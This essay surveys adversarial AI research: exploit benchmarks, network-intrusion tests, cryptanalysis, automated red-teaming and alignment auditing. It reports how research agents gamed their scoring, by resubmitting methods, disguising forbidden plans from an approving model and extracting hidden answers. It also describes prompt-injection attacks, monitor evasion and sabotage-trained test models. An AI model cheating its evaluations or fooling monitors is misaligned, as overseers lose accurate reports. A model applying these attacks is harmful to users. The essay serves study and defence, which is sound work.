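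A program, rather than a person or model, grades each ExploitBench run. It compares how the flawed and repaired versions of V8 behave. For the higher levels, it sets challenges that only a working exploit can meet and repeats them under several random memory layouts. An AI can't pass by guessing what an examiner would like to see, but the transcripts are also scanned for other kinds of cheating.

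In one run, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark, had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The hard part was controlling the state of memory through a long chain of steps, and reasoning about another person would not have made that easier.

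Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on Epoch AI's combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better in June. All these figures are now half a year old and are best read as lower bounds on current capability.

### Networks with and without defenders

After taking over one program, an intruder normally has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated networks to test how well AI models can do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human professional an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts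 and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial plant, though it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial part. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version released to partners in April completed this network too, again in 3 of 10 attempts.

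AISI points out that neither simulated network had active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In the terms of question 1, an unguarded network is a large fixed target, and the attacker can try every way in without having to avoid detection.

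Attacking a system is different when a security team is monitoring it. The team's analysts check records of which accounts logged in, which commands they ran and which files they opened, looking for activity that ordinary business would not explain. An intruder can sometimes finish before the analysts react. Otherwise, the intruder has to deceive them by passing for an employee or a routine process, and it helps to know what this particular team checks and what it has learned to ignore.

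Those analysts do much the same work as the overseers of an AI agent, who read a similar record of commands and files and ask a similar question about it. The worry about giving models practice at deceiving overseers therefore applies more here than to any other work in this section. AISI intends to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its future simulations, because undefended ones are becoming too easy. That will make the tests more realistic, since real targets already have defenders, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. But if a developer used such networks for training, it would also reward a model for evading people who are looking for it.

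### Security games and Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have gone further than anyone else in removing the opponent's psychology from adversarial work. They state what it means for a cipher to be secure as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who follows fixed rules:

1. The challenger generates a secret key at random.
2. The attacker may ask for the encryption of any messages, and sees the results.
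3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a fair coin and encrypts one of them.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which message it was.

Someone who ignores the ciphertext and guesses will be right half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures how much better, or how consistently worse, the guesses are:

advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|.

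The bars take the absolute value, because an attacker who is always wrong could reverse each answer and always be right. The advantage therefore ranges from 0 to 1/2. If a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker can ask for the encryption of both messages, compare the results with the challenge, and always be right. The advantage is then 1/2, so the cipher fails no matter how thoroughly it scrambles the text.

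A little advantage is unavoidable. An attacker who tries one random key out of 2^128 will find the right one with probability 2^−128 and can otherwise guess by tossing a coin, which gives an advantage of about 2^−129. The definition therefore requires only that every efficient attacker's advantage be negligible. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial.

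Requiring security against "every efficient attacker" applies the worst-case reasoning of the two-route game to the largest advantage that any efficient method could achieve. The requirement already covers clever attackers, lazy ones and ones with unusual theories of ciphers, so the defender doesn't need to predict which kind will attack.

In an 1883 treatise on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed what a designer should assume the attacker knows. His principle, in its modern form, is that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A designer who accepts this doesn't have to guess whether spies have obtained the plans. The key is generated randomly, so the attacker can't work it out by studying a person's habits.

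These conventions replace much of the modelling of people that wartime codebreakers had to do. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park sometimes had the air force lay mines at chosen positions so that the German navy would report them in code, which gave the codebreakers messages whose contents they could largely predict. They had to foresee how the navy would react, and the trick worked only as long as the Germans took the mines for ordinary ones. In the modern game, the attacker gets such messages by requesting them at step 2.

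Cryptanalysts sometimes assume an extremely capable attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack builds on earlier work in which the attacker obtains encryptions of 2^105 chosen plaintexts. No real attacker could collect that many, but the purpose is to measure the cipher's strength.

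Researchers still have to judge mainly what equipment the attacker has, and in particular whether it includes a quantum computer. A security game also covers only the moves its author wrote down, so a cipher that passes can still fail because a programmer implemented it badly or a user gave away the key. And a security proof normally shows only that breaking the scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. Cryptanalysts spend much of their time testing whether the problem really is hard.

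### What AI has found

In the July work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview on two targets, one of which was HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world follows. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its mathematics would allow an attack, but they had not shown whether anyone could find such a symmetry. The model found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a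 separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK along a different mathematical path.

The second target was AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, where Mythos Preview made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The main obstacle was the model's pessimism. It first reported that there was nothing to find, later turned to easy attacks, and at one point proposed switching to another cipher. The researcher sent a few short messages asking for hard and original work, and the model produced its key idea three days after the last message.

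The AES result took longer to check than to find. The attack requires too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Both the HAWK attack and another that Anthropic reported, on 13 of the 24 rounds of a lightweight cipher called LEA, can be run from start to finish. A sceptic can test either one by generating a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Where there is a choice, attacks that can be tested this way are much safer to delegate to an AI, because people can check the results without trusting it.

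The four papers Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 are even further removed from any human opponent. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in spaces of hundreds of dimensions or more. Finding the shortest step from one grid point to another is easy in two dimensions and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in high dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Some encryption schemes use generic lattices. NIST's newer standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured ones, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the schemes more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks until now have ignored that structure and treated both kinds of lattice as equally hard.

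An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gave its running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. To see why this matters in theory, set poly(k) to 1 and take logarithms to base 2. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from 2^64 to 2^81. Against an attack that costs 2^n, the same change would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Larger components would buy far less security than cryptographers had believed.

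The standards don't grow that way, however. They keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which is in the exponent, so the number of operations the attack needs increases steeply. CIRG estimated that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break this way, many more than with attacks already known. Before the paper was out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After its release, he added in an update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the dependence on k. CIRG expects improvements to the attack and leaves open whether they will threaten real systems.

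The other three papers support security. They make up 258 of the 541 pages, according to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* in the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026). They deal largely with reductions between lattice problems. A reduction assumes there is a method for solving problem X, then shows how to use it to solve problem Y. If Y is hard, no such method can exist. The method plays the role of an imaginary attacker, and the proof uses it without examining how it works. This is a pure form of adversarial reasoning that involves nobody to understand or mislead. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the NIST standards, and CIRG likewise took the findings as meaningful support for generic lattices.

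Google DeepMind's results of November 2026 concern RSA, an older system in which the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can act as the key's owner. A report carried by Digg that month, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, says that AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One is an arithmetic problem, factoring such keys in bulk. The other gets around older protections on digital signatures. A forged signature deceives whoever relies on it, but a researcher can work out how to forge one without deceiving anyone, because the forgery only has to satisfy a mathematical check.

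*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) shows the same separation. Its agents propose many lines of attack, nearly all of them wrong, and exact calculation filters out the ones that fail. This process broke eight published constructions. One was an electronic voting protocol meant to let coerced voters hide how they had voted, and the attack showed that it did not. The protocol was designed to deal with threats and lies between people, but the methods that broke these constructions were algebraic.

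### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

One recent success depended on what a person had done. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a particular curve, and several US standard curves come from starting numbers, or seeds, that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds leading to curves it secretly knew how to break. The security game can't address that suspicion, because it takes the published constants as given, regardless of who chose them or why.

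An NSA employee reportedly remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so human searchers tried guessing phrases. In October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

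This was a mild kind of reasoning about a person. The person had acted decades earlier and could not respond, and the model did not have to convince anyone of anything. Ideas about the person's sense of humour had led the search astray. The search succeeded through a guess about which tool a programmer of the time would have used, and running the tool again showed whether the guess was right.

### Scoring the two fields

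| Research job | Fixed or responsive target? | Must predict a particular mind? | Needs a false belief? | Resembles overseers or graders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in a program | fixed | helps | no | no |
| Breaking into a defended network | responsive | helps | yes | partly |
| Cryptanalysis | fixed | no | no | no |

The network row describes an intrusion that has to last while somebody is watching, because that is the hardest kind. Its entry for predicting a mind is "helps" because an intruder can get far with general caution, avoiding whatever any competent team would notice. The cryptanalysis row covers schemes with randomly generated keys. Its second entry would change to "helps" for guessing passwords that people chose, or for tracing constants, as with the seeds.

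The challenger in a security game answers the attacker's requests by a rule fixed in advance, however odd the requests are. A cipher therefore doesn't adapt to an attacker the way a security team would, since the team would become suspicious if it received a million strange questions.

The common description of these fields as adversarial in aim but mostly not in the reasoning they need is therefore about right for two of the three jobs. For those two, the part of Yudkowsky's premise 1 about adversarial reasoning holds, but the part about other minds does not. Both jobs require constantly searching for what a designer overlooked. An AI could carry that habit over to the program that scores it without any notion of what its overseers believe, and the table does not capture this risk.

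The evidence is also biased toward fixed targets, partly because a machine can score them so easily. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's networks all leave out the live defender, so they provide little evidence of how good models are at the part of the work that involves other minds. In cryptanalysis, the public record is incomplete. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption because of weaknesses that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports a joint statement by the two companies saying that these weaknesses are separate from the lattice papers. The details are unpublished, so outsiders can't check what kind of reasoning it took to find them.

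Vulnerability research on a copy of a program in a closed environment belongs in the table's first row. The same assignment with access to a live network belongs in the second row as soon as anyone on the other side might notice, even if the AI's instructions are identical.

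## Red-teaming of AI models

A language model under attack reacts to what the attacker writes, as a security team would, but like a cipher it normally keeps no memory of the exchange.

Red-teamers test mainly for jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, and for prompt injections. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or web page, while working for someone else. The model should treat that text only as information, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys the instructions.

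### Red-teaming as an optimisation problem

Write x for the attacker's text, T(x) for the target's reply, which can vary from one try to the next, and s for the score that a grader gives the reply. The attacker looks for

the x in X that maximises the average of s(T(x)),

where X is the set of permitted attacks. Without limits on X, an attacker could score well without finding a real weakness. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, let OpenAI's attacker alter one search result or a few minor files, but not the user's instructions, and gave a score of zero to any attack that broke these limits.

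An attack's success rate means little unless you know how many tries were allowed. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works on 20 per cent of single tries therefore has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

A developer who wants to repair a model also needs many different attacks, because a model trained against one trick may learn to resist only that trick. The goal is then a set of attacks that maximises

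average score + λ × variety,

where λ sets how much variety counts, and researchers measure variety by comparing the attacks' wording or meaning. Adding such a term can backfire. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), it sometimes produced attackers that were more varied and did better on new goals, but it also made training less stable and ruined some runs.

### Automated search

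The simplest methods treat the target as a function that turns text into a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) used one to test monitors that look for users seeking help with cyberattacks. Some of these monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. A successful attack had to get past the monitor and also draw a harmful reply from Gemini. A grader compared that reply with the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original, undisguised request. This stopped the attacker from succeeding by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one.

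At first, an attacker model had ten turns at each request and learned after each turn whether the attempt had worked. Kramár and colleagues compared this with ten fresh first attempts, using the formula above. Over 100 requests, with 20 runs of each, the fresh attempts did better on average. They therefore dropped the extra turns and used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program or text, building on the highest-scoring versions. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 20 to 26 per cent.

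AlphaEvolve needs only the scores, not a theory of how Gemini reads a prompt. The attacker model does account for how a prompt will be read, since it hides the request inside a story, but learning about Gemini in particular did not help it.

The search also exploited a flaw in its grader. In early runs, it sometimes wrote attacks so long that they crashed the servers, and the grader counted the missing replies as successes. A search for vulnerabilities could exploit a flawed grader in the same way.

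### Attackers that learn from the target's replies

Reinforcement learning can train a model to specialize in attacking other models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained this way against the company's browser agent. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the target on it and returns a full record of the target's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version.

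In OpenAI's published example, the trained attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign.

A simulated target reduces the need for opponent modelling in one way, because an attacker can test a draft instead of predicting the result. But each test also shows why the target trusted or rejected the text, which outside attackers can't see because OpenAI keeps the reasoning traces private. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured how much this information helps. Attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 39 per cent of test scenarios against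 another copy of that model when they could see its reasoning, and 27 per cent when they couldn't. Against the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 8 per cent and zero. Against two older models, the difference was only two percentage points, which could easily be noise with 100 scenarios.

The evidence conflicts on whether feedback helps an untrained attacker. Kramár and colleagues found that it did not. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker did better by repeatedly revising its drafts than by making the same number of independent attempts, and that the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacker in the Wallace experiment received much richer feedback, including the target's full response and comments from judge models. That may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

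### Self-play

An attacker trained against a frozen target tends to find one trick and repeat it. In self-play, the defender trains at the same time, so old tricks stop working. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both roles in a method they call Self-RedTeam. The model rewrites a request to disguise it and then, as defender, answers the disguised version. A judge model scores the result. In its basic form, the game is

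min over attackers of [ max over defenders of the average of r(x, y) ],

where x is the attack, y is the reply, and r is a rating from −1 to 1. Harmful replies get negative ratings, and a plain refusal gets 0.

Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own play. The defender could always refuse and get 0, so its average rating must be at least 0. The attacker is already using the attacks that produce the lowest ratings, so no other attack can push the rating below that average. Every attack therefore gets a reply that the judge considers safe. Training may never reach this equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues use a more complicated reward in practice, so the theorem is a reason to try self-play but doesn't guarantee a safe model.

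The practical reward also lets the attacker win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. Otherwise, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Self-play made the models considerably harder to fool. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, it cut a 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rate from 74 to 37 per cent. It also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30 per cent. The attacker and defender each plan in written reasoning that the other cannot see, and the attacks were least varied when the researchers removed this step.

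This training rewards a model for privately planning how to disguise a request from a reader that is learning to detect disguises, which is close to the practice Yudkowsky worried about. But the reader is the same model in another role, and it never checks the attacker's work as an overseer would. The training also makes the model better at refusing harmful requests.

*ACEA* (2026) lists four successors to Self-RedTeam and notes that some methods use separate models as attacker and defender, because training one model for both roles can pull it in conflicting directions. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft used separate models in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They found that removing a model's safety training does not automatically make it a good attacker, so it has to be trained to attack. Models that reason before answering often recognised the task as adversarial and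 held back, so the researchers rewarded reasoning that committed to the attack. The attacks still became less varied over training, and two known remedies did not fix this.

OpenAI has run self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They started from GPT-5.5 and set it against many defenders. Earlier attackers that faced only one defender had often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against several, the attacker did better by probing each defender for its particular weakness, which is a practical form of opponent modelling. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others.

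GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. In a live test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model on the competition scenarios was below 4 per cent.

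Some of OpenAI's trained attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. If the target model had to avoid unusual symbols, an attacker might ask for a reply in Chinese, which the grader's code counted as a violation. The attacker received the reward even though the target had done nothing harmful.

### More capable attackers and more capable targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how jailbreaking depends on the general ability of the attacker and the target. They removed the safety training from 22 openly available models so that none would refuse to attack, then tested more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate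 model judged which attempts succeeded.

A model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, served as the measure of its general ability. An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success fell sharply once the target model's score exceeded the attacker's.

To describe the gap between them, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p, written as a fraction, to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Their median fit across targets is

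logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

The predicted success rate is about 31 per cent when the attacker and target have equal scores, about 66 per cent when the attacker scores 0.7 and the target 0.5, and about 9 per cent when those scores are reversed. Panfilov and colleagues applied the formula to people, assuming a human score of 0.898, and predicted that human red-teamers would gradually lose effectiveness as models improved.

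Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in the exam's social-science subjects, which included psychology, health and philosophy, than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. The evidence is weak, because capable models do well in nearly every subject and all the correlations were high. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't measure how persuasive a model is.

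The November 2026 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are a partial replication that used prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. Sixteen agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and leaderboards, and had up to 320 tries per scenario. They had to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a target could not pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous. The experiments ran without Google's defences outside the model.

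Stronger attackers again did better. Within 150 tries, agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash broke an average of 58 per cent of scenarios across seven targets, and agents running on Gemini 4 Argon broke 77 per cent. The results for targets fit the 2025 study less well. Successive Gemini models were harder to break, and Argon resisted its own attacks in 66 per cent of scenarios even with the full number of tries. But Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash resisted attacks in only 1 per cent of scenarios despite doing well on standard benchmarks, so general ability alone doesn't make a model robust. The exceptions in the 2025 study support this. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety.

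Kurakin and colleagues found a link between attack success and technical skill. The ranking of five attackers roughly matched their scores on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Argon reached 87 per cent of the benchmark's capabilities and broke 13 per cent of scenarios against itself, while the other four reached at most 54 per cent and broke no more than about 3 per cent. With only five models, this could simply reflect general ability. The attackers' records showed that Argon moved to promising strategies sooner, was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and was better at wording the request so that the target would not become suspicious. The last two skills depend on judging how a reader will interpret a text.

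Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula might fail if someone trained a weaker model specifically to attack. GPT-Red's results partly support this. On ten data-theft tasks that it had not trained on, it did about as well on the easy ones as GPT-5.5, the model it started from, and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. So premise 2, that training on the work builds skill at it, holds for red-teaming. The section "Whether attack training carries over to other settings" covers whether such training also changes a model's conduct elsewhere.

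### Is the target a mechanism?

You could object that a language model is only a mechanism, so attacking one teaches nothing about minds. Some attacks fit this view. AlphaEvolve raised the success rate without explaining why its changes worked, and GPT-Red learned to extract a secret number by narrowing the range it could be in, much as a program searches a sorted list. When OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison misleading.

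Methods of persuasion that work on people also work on language models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven classic principles of influence raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35 to 51 per cent on average. The most effective was commitment, in which a person who has agreed to something small finds it harder to refuse something larger. In other experiments it cites, moving step by step from innocent requests to harmful ones succeeded 84 to 94 per cent of the time on average. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that sustained persuasion gradually changes what models say they believe. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

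A model may grant a bigger favour after a small one simply because it learned from human writing, in which people often do the same. These experiments therefore don't prove that it has beliefs or feels bound by a commitment. Yudkowsky's worry, though, is about what the attacker learns, and an attacker could learn techniques that work on both people and models whatever is going on inside the target. The experiments show that human persuasion works on models, but not that an attacker trained on models gets better at persuading people.

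The objection is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many of an AI's overseers and graders are language models too. A trick that works only on a language model's mechanism could still work on a monitor built the same way.

### Scoring the methods

| Method | Fixed or responsive target? | Must predict a particular mind? | Needs a false belief? | Resembles overseers or graders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
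| Automated search | responsive | no | helps | partly |
| Attacker trained on the target's replies | responsive | helps | yes | partly |
| Self-play | responsive | helps | yes | partly |
| **Red-teaming an AI model** | responsive | helps | yes | partly |

Here a model counts as having a false belief if it acts as though something false were true. The "yes" entries describe prompt injection against a model trained to ignore outsiders' instructions. Such an attack generally has to make the planted text look like something the model should act on. Many jailbreaks also use disguise, but some don't need it, so the entry for an attacker trained only on jailbreaks would be "helps".

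The first column hides one difference: a self-play defender adapts from one round of training to the next, and a frozen model does not.

The last column is marked "partly" because the target, like an overseer, reads text and decides whether to trust it, but doesn't normally check the attacker's own work. The entry becomes "closely" if the job includes evading the kind of monitors used on AI agents. The next section covers auditor models, which have a separate row in the main table.

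The table also doesn't show whether the attacker is being trained or only used. Kurakin and colleagues changed no weights, but their attackers could still improve by keeping a list of strategies. When agents running on Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a list that was kept empty, the target resisted 35 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries. When each new kind of successful attack was added to the list for use in later scenarios, the target resisted only 5 per cent. Red-teaming without training can therefore still build considerable skill, but that skill is stored in notes that people can read, edit and delete.

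## Alignment research on deception

A red-teamer succeeds by making a model misbehave. Alignment researchers who study deception have something harder to establish, namely what a model would do if it believed nobody was testing it. Their work has five parts, and each needs a different kind of reasoning:

- designing training methods that make a model more honest;
- interpreting a model's internals, meaning its weights and the numbers it computes as it works;
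- building models with known faults, on which to try out methods of detection;
- auditing, which means searching a finished model for bad conduct or hidden aims;
- judging whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe.

AI agents have made the most progress on the first part. They also do much of the work in auditing, where deception is most needed.

### Designing training methods

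The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained smaller models, belongs to the first part. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the full design. For each of ten failures, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others proposed and tested methods for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method itself.

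Three to five public benchmarks supplied the score for each failure. On each benchmark, a separate evaluator worked out how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so it didn't pay to improve only the easy ones. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

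Deception here meant that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. The agents optimised the scores of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on three parts of the MASK benchmark. The final test was DeceptionBench, which the agents' briefing never mentioned. The best method improved the model's results on DeceptionBench, worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and reduced deception in longer conversations run by an auditor model. Chen and colleagues chose a final test that involves the same cause of lying as MASK but in new situations. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, and that fixing one may not fix the other. Scheming would be a third fault, which they did not test for.

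The agents outperformed 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas, and for three of the seven failures in the comparison, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. Still, human guidance did not seem to improve the agents' results. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

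The check on general ability could also miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for deception and four other failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, the repaired version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising that same audit score, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on a test it had never seen.

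None of this required much opponent modelling, because the benchmarks were fixed. The agents needed to know about training methods and the causes of lying, but the assignment gave them no opponent to outguess. A few of them still treated the overseer as an opponent, since it was the only part of the set-up that could refuse them. A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a lucky score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved its code (some attempts fell into more than one group). No attempt of the last two kinds reached the top three on its leaderboard.

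Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a more open problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, much as people may have to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. The measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. On predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

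Their methods generalized less well than that figure suggests. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, and the half-point gain was within the noise.

These agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and on the coding task they ran the programs. They also recovered some hidden answers by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. The agents were reasoning adversarially against a fixed scoring service, with no other mind involved, and they queried it much as an attacker queries the challenger in a cryptographic security game.

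### Models with known faults

To test whether a method can detect hidden aims, researchers need models that they know have them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. Before they were trained not to confess, models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents about themselves confessed on 51 per cent of test questions, and those that had learned it from example conversations confessed on 9 per cent. The more effective form of this training reduced both figures to 2 per cent or less.

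The amount of adversarial reasoning a builder needs depends on the fault, from almost none for flattery to a lot for hidden sabotage. To create models that sabotage Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a version of Claude write the training examples for *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. One set of instructions was to do as much damage as possible, and another was to sabotage the work without a monitor noticing. To follow the second set, the model had to judge what a reviewer of real Anthropic code would let pass, and such a reviewer closely resembles an AI's own overseers.

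Reading a model's internals is much less adversarial, because the weights stay the same while a researcher studies them, and the researcher guesses what the model may be hiding only to decide where to look. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator several tools for reading internals. The most useful was the activation oracle, a model that answers questions about what another model is computing. In one group of models, it raised the investigator's success rate at finding hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. Across all the models, however, tools that read internals helped less than tools that generated varied prompts, and helped mainly with the easier models.

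### How an auditor model works

The best-known auditor is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the company has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and passed its development to that non-profit organisation in May. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how an audit runs:

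1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which outlines a situation and the conduct to look for.
2. The auditor model invents the details and plays everyone the tested model deals with.
3. When the tested model uses a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for many kinds of conduct.

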